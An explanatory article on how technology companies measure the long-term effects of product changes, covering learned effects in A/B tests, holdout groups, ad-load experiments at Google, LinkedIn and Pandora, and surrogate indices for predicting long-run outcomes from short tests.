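When YouTube made the recommendations on its home page more varied, more users watched at least one video a day, and the difference kept growing during a test of more than four months. Subscription services have a further problem, because a customer who has lost interest still counts as a customer until the next renewal date. Short tests also include too many heavy users, because someone who opens an app once a month may never enter a two-week test.

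### Why waiting longer is not enough

The obvious remedy is to run the test for months and watch the gap between the arms. Suppose version A is the old product and B the new one. The gap in week $t$ has two parts:

$$\text{gap}_t = \tau_t + \delta_t$$

The direct effect $\tau_t$ is how people react to getting B instead of A that week, regardless of what they have seen before. The learned effect $\delta_t$ is how users in arm B behave differently because they have had B for some time.

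However, the direct effect changes with the time of year and with updates to other parts of the product. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang report in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that learned effects in Google's search advertising are often much smaller than direct ones, so a small change in $\tau_t$ can hide $\delta_t$ completely. They tried to correct for these changes with statistical models and found it basically impossible.

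Changes in who is being measured can also look like learning. An analyst might plot the effect of B against the number of days each person has used it. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that the people with the most days of use are the most loyal. If loyal users react to B differently from everyone else, the line will slope even if nobody has learned anything.

### Google's two designs

Google's researchers wanted to measure ads blindness and ads sightedness, their terms for people becoming less or more inclined to click on ads. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) attribute both to the quality of the ads people saw or clicked earlier, including how relevant the ads were and how good their landing pages were. To show this, the team had to separate users' learning from the direct effect by varying who got which version and when.

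| Group | Before | Treatment period | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A | A | A |
| Fixed treatment | A | B every day | A |
| Re-randomized daily | A | B on rare, randomly chosen days, otherwise A | A |

The post-period method uses the first two groups. Google randomly assigns browser cookies, the small files a site uses to recognize a returning browser, to these groups. Both groups first get A, so the team can check that they behave alike. One group then gets B for weeks or months, and afterwards both get A again. Nobody is reacting to B directly in this last phase, so any remaining gap must come from what people learned earlier.

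In an invented example, arm B shows more ads per page than arm A. During the treatment period, users in A click on 10.0% of the ads they see and users in B click on 8.6%. After Google returns everyone to A, the former B users click on 9.6% and the others still click on 10.0%. So about 0.4 points of the original 1.4-point gap came from learned behavior, and the other point was a direct reaction to the fuller page.

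The drawback is that companies get the result only after the treatment ends, which may be months after it began. People who are back on A presumably also start to unlearn what they learned on B, so a late measurement would understate the effect.

The other method gives results while the treatment is still running. Google keeps a large pool of cookies that normally get A. Each day, it draws a new random set from the pool and gives it B for that day only. Since any one cookie is rarely drawn, these users have hardly any experience of B. The team compares them with the fixed treatment arm on the same day, when both groups are getting B:

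$$(\tau_t + \delta_t) - \tau_t = \delta_t$$

A holiday or a software update affects both groups equally, so it doesn't change the difference between them. In the invented example, users new to B would click on 9.0% of ads and users long familiar with it would click on 8.6%, which again gives a learned effect of 0.4 percentage points. Google calls this the cookie-cookie-day comparison.

The team followed ten changes to ad load (the number of ads shown) and ad ranking in this way. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, and a simple curve described the path reasonably well:

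$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_\infty\left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right)$$

Here $\delta_\infty$ is the final learned effect and $\lambda$ is the learning rate, which was the same for all ten changes. A common rate lets a team stop an experiment early. For example, if past studies show that half the learning happens in the first six weeks, and learning has reduced clicks by 2% by then, the final drop should be about 4%. This works only if the new case follows the same curve. Google found that learned effects on mobile phones were still growing after many weeks.

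Critics asked whether Hohnhold and colleagues had measured learning or only some peculiarity of cookies that survive for months. The team answers that the effects follow ad quality, and that there is no reason for ad quality to predict a fault in the cookies. They also ran negative controls and checked that larger changes to the ads produced larger effects. This evidence seems convincing for ads, but it doesn't show that the same curve holds for other features, and the team found changes to the user interface much harder to model.

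Google's design needs many users and changes to the testing software, so according to Sadeghi and colleagues, teams use it only for a few experiments in which they already suspect that users are learning. A simpler version has three groups. One gets A throughout, one gets B throughout, and one starts with A and switches to B halfway. In the second half, the two groups on B differ only in how long they have had it.

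Microsoft's own method requires no special groups. In its simplest form, it takes the gap between the arms in a later week and subtracts the gap in the first week:

$$\hat\delta_t = (B_t - A_t) - (B_1 - A_1)$$

Here $A_t$ and $B_t$ are the average results in the two arms in week $t$. The subtraction isolates learning only if the direct effect is the same in both weeks, which was not true for Google's ads. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that seasonal effects large enough to spoil the estimate are rare. They recommend the method mainly as a quick check. If it shows significant learning, the team should usually run the test for longer.

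### From learned clicks to fewer ads

For a company that sells advertising, a learned effect on clicks eventually becomes an effect on revenue. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, split revenue into four factors, along the lines of Google's work:

$$\text{Revenue} = \text{Sessions} \times \frac{\text{Impressions}}{\text{Session}} \times \frac{\text{Clicks}}{\text{Impression}} \times \frac{\text{Cost}}{\text{Click}}$$

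An impression is one ad shown to one person. Showing more ads raises the second factor immediately, but the other factors may fall later as people learn to ignore ads, visit less often, or become less valuable to advertisers. Suppose a company shows 10% more ads and a short test finds 10% more revenue. If the click rate later falls by 6% and the number of sessions by 5%, revenue ends up at $1.10 \times 0.94 \times 0.95 = 0.98$ of its old level. The company has lost 2% of its revenue through a change that looked like a clear success in the short test, and it could add still more ads based on the next one.

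Because of what it had measured, Google changed the formula that decides which ads appear and in what order. From 2011, the formula accounted for the long-term effect of showing an ad, which gave more weight to how satisfied people were after clicking. On phones, where the learned effects were strong, Google also cut the ad load of its search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. They worked on the advertising system, so their assessment is not independent, but the size of the cut suggests that Google believed it.

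### Which effects a test can select for

A company that keeps people in one arm chooses between versions based on the immediate effect plus the learned effect, $\tau + \delta$, while one that reassigns people every day chooses based on $\tau$ alone. Hohnhold and colleagues don't discuss this selection, but it follows from their separation of the two effects.

The hypothetical app whose notifications slowly form a habit wins under fixed assignment if the test is long enough. Under Google's daily draw, its return rate would stay at 0.50, below its rival's 0.51, and it would lose no matter how long the test ran.

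Re-randomizing daily would not necessarily be better for users, though. Google halved its mobile ad load because fixed assignment had revealed that people were learning to ignore ads. If Google had measured only the direct effect, the extra ads could have kept looking profitable. A company that can't see learned effects loses the incentive to form habits in its users, but also the incentive to avoid wearing them out. A company that measures $\delta$ separately can choose whether to count a positive learned effect as another reason to launch or to investigate what users have learned.

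*Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) suggests considering daily reassignment when there is no need to detect learning and users won't mind a product that changes from day to day. Over two days or more, daily reassignment gives a more precise result than a fixed test with the same number of users, because it brings in new people each day. A fixed test can make up for this with data on the same people from before the test. In the paper's illustration, a fixed test that uses a week of such data remains more precise for up to 11 days.

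Google's *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025) describes a test that kept the same users in the treatment arm from day 1 to day 78 so that the company could examine the effect of prolonged exposure.

### Holdouts

In a holdout, nearly everyone gets the change and only a small group goes without it, which reverses the usual proportions of a test. The comparison measures different effects depending on how much the company withholds from that group.

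| Kind of holdout | What the group does not get | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Single feature | One change | The lasting effect of that change |
| Team | The changes one team launches, often over six to twelve months | What the team's work has added up to |
| Cumulative | Changes from many teams | The combined effect of the company's launches |

When Pinterest introduced badges, the small numbers on an app's icon that announce something new, it ran a holdout on that single feature. Sigerson and colleagues report that badges at first raised daily active users by 7%, but the effect fell to 2.5% over more than a year. Projecting the early result forward would have overestimated the lasting gain almost threefold. Still, 2.5% is many times larger than the gains for which companies usually launch a change. The result shows that people kept responding to badges after the novelty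 had gone, but not whether they found something they wanted in the app or only wanted to make the number disappear.

In Facebook's best-known holdout, users see almost no ads. Since 2013, the company has randomly assigned some new users to this group, which sees no ads apart from a few exceptions, such as some video ads. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) puts the group at 0.5% of all users, which would be around 14.5 million of the 2.9 billion users in 2022. They don't know they are in the group, and because they are assigned when they join, they have never had the normal product.

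The researchers used the group without ads to test whether ads make Facebook less valuable to its users. In spring 2022, they surveyed 53,166 users in 13 countries, about a quarter of them from that group. The survey offered each person one amount between $5 and $100, or its local equivalent, for giving up Facebook for a month. To give the choices real consequences, the researchers carried out 2% of them, and 113 people left Facebook for the month and collected the money.

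The median person without ads wanted $31.95 to leave, and the median person with ads wanted $31.04, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study could probably have detected a true difference of more than $3.18, about a tenth of the value, so any loss from ads is likely smaller than that. Either people don't mind the ads much, or useful ads make up for the irritating ones.

Yet people with ads had spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the week before the survey. Time spent did not track value to the user, which matters for any company that uses time spent as a stand-in for value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that ads may draw people away to other sites.

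The valuations also have weaknesses. The survey covered people who had used Facebook in the previous 30 days, so it missed anyone the ads had driven away for good. The amount a person demands for giving something up may also partly measure habit. A product that had become harder to leave would score well even if people were no better off for using it. Four of the seven authors worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company, and a fifth had worked there during the research.

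### How quickly people react to ads

The Facebook group never switches, so it can't show how a reaction develops over time. LinkedIn's researchers studied this directly by adapting Google's daily comparison to people who log in. They varied the minimum gap between two ads in the mobile feed from three to nine, with six as the normal setting. They kept about a million members on each setting for three months. Another 50 million or so formed the pool, where each member had a 0.42% chance of getting a test setting and otherwise saw the normal feed.

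At LinkedIn, showing more ads raised revenue and reduced clicks per ad. As people learned, the click rate fell further and part of the extra revenue disappeared. But Yan and colleagues found that these learned effects were much smaller than the immediate ones, so a short test would have given roughly the right answer, at least over three months. Most of the learned effects were still changing when the researchers wrote up their results.

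The averages hid a difference between daily and occasional visitors. Daily visitors adjusted quickly and then stayed at their new level, while people who had not visited in the previous month reacted much less at first and took longer to catch up. Total likes, comments and other interactions showed no learned effect because daily visitors produce most of them, but the number of people who interacted at all kept changing. A company that watches only totals can therefore miss a slow change among occasional users, who may be the most likely to leave.

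Waiting made a much greater difference at Pandora, a music service that interrupts songs with audio ads, than at LinkedIn. Pandora gave listeners different ad loads for 21 months. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, listening fell in a straight line as the ad load rose, and more people switched to a paid subscription. The measured sensitivity to ads was about three times what a one-month test would have shown. Sigerson and colleagues add that effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. Audio ads are hard to skip, which may be why Pandora's listeners kept reacting for so long, while readers of LinkedIn's feed had mostly reacted at once.

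The Pandora experiment also provided a rare check on the methods a company can use without a long experiment. A company can use its records to compare listeners who happened to hear more ads with listeners who heard fewer, and adjust for other differences between them. The researchers checked estimates of this kind against the experiment's result. They tried detailed controls, comparisons of the same people over time, and instrumental variables, a technique that uses only the variation in ads caused by something unrelated to the listener. The estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. One likely source of error in such comparisons is that active users differ from others in ways the records don't contain, such as how much free time they have.

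Researchers outside a company can also run long experiments if users agree to install software. For *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, a University of Warwick working paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension. After six weeks of observation, the extension hid most ads for one group and, for another, replaced each person's ads with ads Facebook had chosen for other people. The replacement removed the targeting without changing the number of ads. Each of these groups had its own control group.

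Hiding ads cut the ad load by 82% and raised active time by about 6% over six weeks, though the increase in active time was not statistically significant in the main analysis. The effect remained modest over 19 weeks. People seem to care little how many ads they see in a feed, and Facebook's own holdout also showed a small reaction.

Removing the targeting reduced ad clicks from the start, but six weeks in, it had not significantly changed how much people used Facebook. Over the whole 19 weeks, active time was 13% lower. The researchers suggest that people gradually came to expect a worse experience as they saw more irrelevant ads. A test of ordinary length would have detected the drop in clicks but missed the drop in time spent.

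Facebook's own system responded slightly to the replacement arm and began to supply less well targeted ads, so the results may partly reflect the system's learning as well as the users'. The participants had also joined the study through an ad on Facebook, and people who respond to ads may be unusually tolerant of them. By week 19, a large minority had dropped out, though at similar rates in all arms. Neither intervention had a detectable effect on what people wanted in return for giving up Facebook, but with so few participants this is a much weaker test than the one at Facebook itself.

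### What long experiments cost and miss

Each long experiment ties up users whom other teams want for their own tests, and engineers have to keep an old version of the product working beside the new one. Google's ad studies typically needed about three months of treatment each, so even Google had only a handful of results to generalize from. People in a holdout also go without any improvement the change brings, which matters little for a new font but more for a change meant to protect people, such as the safety change that TikTok withheld from some of its users.

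Long-term measurement is expensive, so companies choose carefully what to follow, and this selection distorts the evidence. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams usually end an ordinary test early if the effect is very large in either direction, and reserve holdouts for the most important changes. Companies therefore have little long-term data on clearly bad versions or on many clear early winners, although early wins are where they would most want to know whether the effect came only from users' curiosity.

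Users who leave cause a subtler error. Suppose each arm has 1,000 people, who visit an average of ten times a month. Version B causes 200 light users to leave, each of whom would have visited four times a month. The remaining 800 still average 11.5 visits. An analyst who averages over active users would conclude that B raised visits by 15%, although total visits fell by 8%. For measures such as clicks and time spent, Sadeghi and colleagues describe a simple remedy, which is to keep the users who left in the average and count their activity as zero.

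This works only if the company can tell who is missing. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* discusses unstable cookies as well as survivorship bias, the error of studying only those who remain. A person who clears their cookies looks like one user who left and another who joined, and may land in the other arm on returning. Someone with a phone and a laptop can be in both arms at once. Coey and Bailey, two researchers at Facebook, show that a cookie-based test measures the effect of treating more of a person's cookies, averaged over people who are treated to different degrees, which differs from the effect of showing a person only the new version. Google repeated the analysis of its news test using only cookies and accounts older than the experiment.

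The treatment may also change during a long test. A team that tests a new interface for a year will keep improving it, and a recommender that trains on new data will change without anyone touching the code. At the end, the company has measured the effect of a series of versions, which may differ from the effect of the version it keeps. It could freeze the product or separate the data of the two arms, but then the experiment would no longer resemble the product after launch.

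The trouble is worst for cumulative holdouts. If $e_i$ is the lasting effect of change $i$ on its own, the holdout measures only

$$H = \sum_i e_i + \text{interactions between the changes},$$

a single number for perhaps hundreds of launches. A positive $H$ is compatible with several changes that did lasting harm, as long as the others did more good. Even if the users outside the holdout had clearly developed a new habit, the company could not tell from $H$ which design was responsible, or whether any single design was.

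Giving each change its own holdout would solve this problem, but it would take too many users. If each of Google's 4,781 search launches in 2023 had its own holdout of 0.1% of users, with no overlap, Google would need nearly five times as many users as it has. The holdouts can overlap, but then many people in them are missing several changes at once, and interactions between those changes again affect the results.

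## How do companies predict long-term effects from short tests?

Long holdouts take too many users to cover most changes, so companies usually have to predict the long-term effect from a week or two of data. The simplest prediction, called an autosurrogate, is that the long-term effect on a metric will equal the short-term effect on the same metric. Some teams multiply the short-term effect by a conversion factor. For example, if version B raises daily active users by 0.3% in its first week, and the effects of similar changes have usually doubled by month six, the team expects a 0.6% increase by then.

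A surrogate index combines several measures of what users did during the test into one prediction. Users may have saved more posts, hidden more of them or come back at different hours, and any of these could help predict whether they will still be using the product in half a year. An autosurrogate leaves out this additional information.

### How a surrogate index works

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out the version that many technology companies now build on. It needs two sets of data. The past data cover users whose early behaviour and long-term outcome the company already knows. The new test covers users whose arm and early behaviour it knows, but whose long-term outcome lies in the future. Write $S$ for the early measures (the surrogates), $X$ for what the company knew about a user beforehand, and $Y$ for the long-term outcome. The index is the average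 outcome among past users with the same early behaviour and background:

$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y \mid S=s,\; X=x,\; \text{past data}\,\right]$$

An analyst estimates this function, usually by regression, and uses it to predict the outcome for every user in the new test. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the arms' average predictions.

Suppose $Y$ is the number of days a user is active in month six, and the company has two surrogates, active days and saved posts in week one. A regression on last year's users gives

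$$\mu = 2 + 2.5 \times \text{active days} + 0.5 \times \text{saved posts}.$$

| | Arm A | Arm B | Difference | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active days, week 1 | 4.00 | 4.10 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Saved posts, week 1 | 3.0 | 2.8 | −0.2 | −0.10 |
| Predicted active days, month 6 | 13.50 | 13.65 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

Each version does better on one of the two early measures. Without an index, people at the launch meeting would have to argue about whether a tenth of a visit is worth a fifth of a saved post. The index combines the two measures using regression weights estimated from data, and B scores higher on it.

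Athey and colleagues tested the method on a randomized trial of a California job-training programme from the late 1980s, with nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results for Riverside County and built the index from people in three other counties. In Riverside, the programme had raised the average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The estimate from the index, using six quarters of data, was 6.1 points. The autosurrogate, which here is the average effect over the same six quarters, was 11.7 points, which was too high because the early gains later faded.

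But with only one quarter of data, the index gave 1.1. Nobody could have known in advance that six quarters would be enough and one would not. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a library of indices that researchers have checked against long-run results, so that people evaluating similar programmes know which measures to collect and for how long.

### What has to be true

The index gives the right answer if three assumptions hold. In the table, $W$ is the user's arm, and $P$ shows whether the user belongs to the new test ($E$) or to the past data. $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the outcomes the same person would have in arm B and in arm A, and $S(1)$ and $S(0)$ are defined the same way. $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", and whatever follows the bar is held fixed.

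| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | $W \perp (Y(0),Y(1),S(0),S(1)) \mid X, P=E$ | Among people with the same background, chance alone decides who is in which arm |
| Surrogacy | $W \perp Y \mid S, X, P=E$ | If two people in the test have the same background and early behaviour, their arm gives no further information about their outcome |
| Comparability | $P \perp Y \mid S, X$ | The same early behaviour goes with the same later outcomes in the new test as in the past data |

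Random assignment ensures unconfoundedness. The company can't check the other two assumptions with the data it has, because nobody in those data has both a known arm and a known long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues show that if there is no limit on how badly surrogacy can fail or on what values the outcome can take, the data are consistent with any long-term effect, however large or negative.

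If only surrogacy fails, the true effect differs from the estimate by a weighted average, over all patterns of early behaviour $s$, of

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s, \text{arm B}] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s, \text{arm A}].$$

An index that predicts long-term outcomes from early behavior misses any difference in those outcomes between people in the two arms who behaved alike at first. If a slow change in users doesn't show in the first week's data, the index misses it entirely. For example, two people may each open an app four times in that week, one because the posts were good and the other because the app kept prompting them. An index that counts only visits predicts the same long-term outcome for both.

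Surrogacy is also harder to justify for product changes because a new ranking algorithm, unlike a training course, stays in place and keeps affecting people long after the company has stopped collecting the surrogates. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* proposes a framework for such persistent treatments, where the long-term effect depends on the treatment itself as well as on user attributes and short-term metrics. Sigerson and colleagues still list persistent treatments among the open problems in their report on the August 2026 industry workshop.

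Comparability is most likely to fail when a company tests a new kind of change. In an example from Athey and colleagues, a company learns from informative advertisements that people who click tend to buy. It then tests a clickbait advertisement, which draws clicks from people with no interest in the product. The old link between clicks and purchases no longer holds, so an index based on clicks alone predicts too many sales. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index would reduce the error, since people who clicked by mistake or out of curiosity leave quickly.

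### When the proxy rises and the outcome falls

In the worst case, the prediction gets the direction of the effect wrong. A surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment raises a proxy that is associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes the standard example, a heart drug that reduced ventricular arrhythmias, a dangerous kind of irregular heartbeat. People with fewer arrhythmias were less likely to die of heart disease. Regulators approved the drug, but later trials found that it significantly raised the risk of cardiac death.

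*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* reports three questions that the methodologist VanderWeele suggests for judging the danger. All three also apply to platforms.

A treatment might harm the long-term outcome in a way that the short-term proxy doesn't capture. For example, frequent notifications bring people back this week, but they may also irritate people into deleting the app.

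A proxy can mislead when something else causes both it and the long-term outcome. People with a lot of free time visit often in their first week and are still visiting in month six, but getting a busy person to visit once more doesn't give that person more free time. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that such a hidden cause breaks surrogacy even if the early measures carry the whole effect of the treatment. An index that ignores the hidden cause overestimates long-term effects, and engagement can then rise while retention falls. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) offers one way to correct the index when hidden causes are present.

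A proxy can mislead when the treatment moves it for different people than those for whom it matters most. Suppose a change adds 0.3 weekly visits for occasional users, for whom each weekly visit adds 0.5 active days in month six, and removes 0.1 for regular users, for whom each adds 3 days. If the two groups are equally large, average visits rise by 0.1 while average active days fall by 0.075. An index that includes the type of user in $X$ could detect this loss, but one built on averages would score the change as an improvement.

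A participant at the industry workshop described how a company can itself cause the paradox. In past tests, changes that raised engagement on day 7 also raised it on day 60. A team therefore tries to raise day-7 engagement by sending a notification every seven days. Sigerson and colleagues call this metric gaming. The earlier changes presumably raised engagement on both days because people liked the product more, whereas the notification raises day-7 engagement directly.

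Suppose that in the past, each extra percentage point of users active on day 7 came with an extra 0.6 points on day 60. Notifications sent every seven days add 5 points on day 7, so the team predicts a gain of 3 points on day 60. But no notification goes out on day 60, so activity that day is no higher than before, and it is lower if the notifications have driven some people away.

This can happen unintentionally. A team might try notifications every five, six, seven and eight days and judge each schedule by activity on day 7. The seven-day schedule would probably win.

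How bad the result is depends on how the harm relates to the proxy. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that a drug's lethal side effects may be unrelated to how much it improves the proxy. In that case, drugs that improve the proxy more still tend to improve survival more. If the side effects grow with the improvement, improving the proxy may not improve survival. Notifications look more like the second case, because the same messages produce both the visits and the irritation.

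### Netflix's 200 tests

The best-known check of short-term predictions on a platform comes from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, took 200 tests of personalization algorithms, with 1,098 arms in total, and asked whether 14 days of data would have led to the same decisions as 63 days. The long-term outcome was the average of a daily measure over all 63 days. Their index used only earlier values of that same measure, with a separate weight for each day:

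$$\hat\mu_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{14} \beta_t\, Y_{it}$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is the value for user $i$ on day $t$. The team calls this an auto-surrogate model, a slightly more elaborate version of the plain autosurrogate. They learned the weights either from the same users before the test or from another test in the same part of the product, and both methods worked about equally well.

The two-week index and the two-month result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the arms that would have been launched based on the index, 79% also had a clearly positive result at two months. These made up 65% of all arms with a clearly positive two-month result. No arm with a clearly negative two-month result would have been launched.

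Netflix took this as an argument for shorter tests. Moving from two months to two weeks could at most quadruple the number of tests. A company that misses 35% of its winners needs only about 53% more tests to make up for them, if the extra ideas are as good as the old ones and the gains add up. The argument is about profit from testing, but it applies equally to the strength of the selection, because a company that runs shorter tests takes many more optimization steps a year.

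The 95% is less impressive than it sounds. About 79% of the arms had no clear effect at two months, so someone who answered "no effect" every time would have agreed with the two-month result in 79% of cases. The index was even more cautious and found no clear effect in about 86.5% of arms. (If both percentages cover the same arms, the two methods must have disagreed on at least 7.5% of them, which doesn't quite fit the headline figure.)

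The two-month average also includes the first 14 days, which make up 22% of it. Suppose a change raises viewing by 1% for two weeks, while it is new, and lowers it by 0.2% from then on. Its 63-day average would still be slightly positive, at 0.07%. A company could launch the change on the two-week data, see that the two-month result was also positive, and never notice that the change had been reducing viewing since the third week.

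Agreement on decisions also doesn't show whether the predicted size of the effect is right, because a prediction three times too large leads to the same launch as a correct one. Nor does it show whether people watched more because they enjoyed it, since both sides of the comparison use the same measure of behaviour.

### Learning the weights from users or from experiments

The weights in an index can come from differences between people or differences between tests. An observational index is based on whether users who did more of something in week one were more active in month six. An experimental index is based on whether tested changes that raised that behavior in week one also raised activity in month six.

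The workshop participants expected observational indices to be biased, mainly because of hidden causes such as free time. Pandora's long test of audio ads supports this expectation, since observational methods sometimes got the sign of the effect wrong. But the direction of the bias is hard to know in advance. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) compared surrogate estimates with the real results of nine long-run randomized trials in development economics. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, perhaps because important surrogates were missing.

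A biased index can still be useful. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a field test in which, after the first month, estimates from an index became indistinguishable from the effects on actual 18-month revenue. A targeting policy trained directly on the first months' revenue did not detectably beat the status quo. At the workshop, participants from two companies with observational indices said they would mostly have made the same launch decisions if they had known the true long-term results.

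Sigerson and colleagues also warn that an index's confidence intervals can be misleadingly narrow. They are often much narrower than those for the real outcome because the index leaves out everything that happens to users later for reasons unrelated to their early behaviour. The intervals reflect only sampling error, so a hidden cause can put the true effect far outside them.

An experimental index avoids the problem of free time because random assignment puts busy and idle people in both arms. The obvious but flawed way to build one is to take many past tests that ran long enough to measure the long-term outcome, plot each test's effect on the proxy against its effect on that outcome, and fit a line.

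In any single test, one arm will by chance have slightly keener users, so it will score higher on both the proxy and the outcome even if the two versions are identical. Statisticians call this correlated measurement error. To show it, Sigerson and colleagues suggest randomly reassigning the users in each past test to two imaginary arms, regardless of which version they received. The true effect in these placebo tests is zero. Yet if keen users score high on both measures, a plot of the placebo results shows a clear upward slope, caused only by chance differences between the arms.

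Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, work out how large the error is. With one proxy $S$, one outcome $Y$ and $n$ users per test, the fitted slope tends towards

$$\frac{\Lambda_{SY} + \tfrac{4}{n}\,\Omega_{SY}}{\Lambda_{SS} + \tfrac{4}{n}\,\Omega_{SS}}.$$

$\Lambda_{SS}$ measures how much the true effects on the proxy vary between tests, and $\Lambda_{SY}$ measures how the true effects on the proxy and the outcome vary together. $\Omega_{SS}$ and $\Omega_{SY}$ measure the same things among individual users.

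Suppose a company uses clicks as a proxy for retention, but the changes that raise clicks do so through clickbait, which lowers retention. Let the true effects on clicks have variance $\Lambda_{SS}=1$ and covariance $\Lambda_{SY}=-0.5$ with the true effects on retention, so the true slope is −0.5. Among individual users, however, clicks and retention rise together, and in small tests the resulting noise adds 4 to the variance and 2 to the covariance. The fitted slope is then $(-0.5+2)/(1+4) = 0.3$, and the company wrongly concludes that clickbait improves retention. Adding more tests of the same size won't help, because each has the same correlated noise. With 16 times as many users per test, the noise terms shrink to 0.25 and 0.125, and the fitted slope is −0.3, which has the right sign but is still too close to zero.

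Netflix has seen a milder form of this in its own data. Across 96 comparisons, the slope between a short-term and a long-term metric was about 50% steeper when the team cut each test to one million users than with 15 million.

One correction subtracts the noise, which a company can estimate from how clicks and retention vary together among users. It can measure this very precisely because it can use its whole user base. In the example, subtracting 2 from the top of the fraction and 4 from the bottom gives back −0.5. At Netflix, this correction removed about 63% of the bias in the observed covariance. Another correction splits each test's users at random into two halves, then takes the effect on the proxy from one half and the effect on the outcome from the other, so that the chance errors in the two effects are independent. The jackknife extends this by leaving out one user at a time, which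 takes a lot of computation with millions of users.

Simpler remedies also have drawbacks. Larger tests take users away from other tests. An analyst can use only the tests with the strongest effects, but these are outliers and may not show the same relationship between short-term and long-term effects as ordinary changes. Dropping noisy metrics may remove the one through which a change produces its long-term effect. A company can also skip modelling causes and check which decision rule would have produced the best long-term results in past tests.

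None of this corrects for past tests that don't resemble the new one. If earlier changes that raised visits also irritated people, a slope learned from those tests already includes the usual amount of irritation, which is an advantage over an observational index. But the predicted long-term effect will still be too favorable for a change that irritates people more than usual.

### What companies trust in practice

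Participants at the August 2026 workshop agreed that experimental indices are better where a company can build them, but most companies can't. An index with ten components needs at least ten suitable long-run experiments, and many companies have too few. The experiments also have to involve a similar kind of change, because an index learned from notification tests can be badly misleading for a ranking change. Even notification tests go out of date as the notifications change. One participant disagreed and thought that broadly defined indices can work across different kinds of change.

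The participants also found that a plain autosurrogate is often hard to beat, but they judged it mainly by whether it leads to the same launch decision as the long-term result, which is an easier standard than predicting the size of the effect. Autosurrogates do poorly in a few situations. Monthly activity has no equivalent in a two-week test. People may book a holiday only once a year, so a travel site needs earlier signs of intent. A change can raise short-term revenue but reduce engagement, which later lowers revenue. New products and radical redesigns have little past data.

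Another reason to keep to simple measures is that people have to act on them. An index with dozens of components and a flexible model may make surrogacy more plausible, but participants said that teams stop trusting an index if nobody can explain why it moved. Most participants were sceptical of black boxes. *A White Box Framework for Estimating Long-Term Experimental Impact via Short-Term Metrics*, by Toh, Zheng and colleagues at the games platform Roblox, links each short-term metric to the north star through the mechanisms thought to drive it.

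An index that people can read probably also protects against some accidental gaming. If the whole predicted gain comes from visits on day 7 and the change is a weekly notification, a reviewer can see the problem. But a team that wants to launch its change can also see which number to raise.

The participants insisted that a company can't know whether its index works without running at least some long experiments. Even a few are worth running, because checking an index takes far fewer experiments than learning one. These checks often have little statistical power, so a wrong index can still pass. The participants thought that effects rarely change sign over time, but agreed that there is little systematic public evidence on this.

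### Newer methods

Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, deals with a common situation in which the company can already see the north star during the test, but the effect on it is too small to detect reliably. Should the team trust the precise proxy or the noisy outcome? Chou's answer is to launch on a mixture,

$$\hat Z = a\hat P + (1-a)\hat Y,$$

where $\hat P$ and $\hat Y$ are the estimated effects on proxy and north star. The weight $a$ rises with the quality of the proxy, as measured in past tests, and falls as the test gets larger.

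Chou applied this to 15 Netflix tests with 50 arms, with clicks as the proxy and plays as the north star. About 60% of arms had a significant effect on clicks, but only about 25% did on plays. At a typical size of 5 million users per arm, the best mixture put 52% of the weight on clicks and 48% on plays. Below about 2 million users per arm, it put all the weight on clicks, and at 25 million it put about 90% on plays. The mixture had higher expected returns than either metric alone at every size in the data.

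Chou's simulations also show that when a change has no effect on the north star, a company that relies on the proxy alone launches it more than 5% of the time, the nominal error rate. Unless the proxy and north star are perfectly aligned, larger tests make this worse, because they can detect even a tiny movement in the proxy when the north star hasn't moved.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that needs no data on individual users. It uses 196 past experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. For each new test, the method finds the past tests whose daily effects followed the most similar path at the start, then fits a regression to those tests to predict the later effect. Using effects from days 6 to 19, it predicted the effect on day 55 more accurately than methods that forecast each arm's average outcome and then take the difference.

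The DoorDash data also give a reason to doubt the usual assumptions. If surrogacy and comparability held and the relationships were linear, treatment effects should have followed the same trend over time as ordinary outcomes in the control arms, and they clearly did not. Hartog and colleagues could not compare their method with a user-level surrogate index because they had only aggregated data. Their theory also assumes tests so large that chance differences in which users are sampled are negligible, so it does not account for the correlated error that was a problem for Netflix.

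Matching would help against gaming only if the reservoir contains earlier cases of the same trick. If a manipulative design looks like a good change for its first three weeks, matching would pair it with good changes and give it their forecast.

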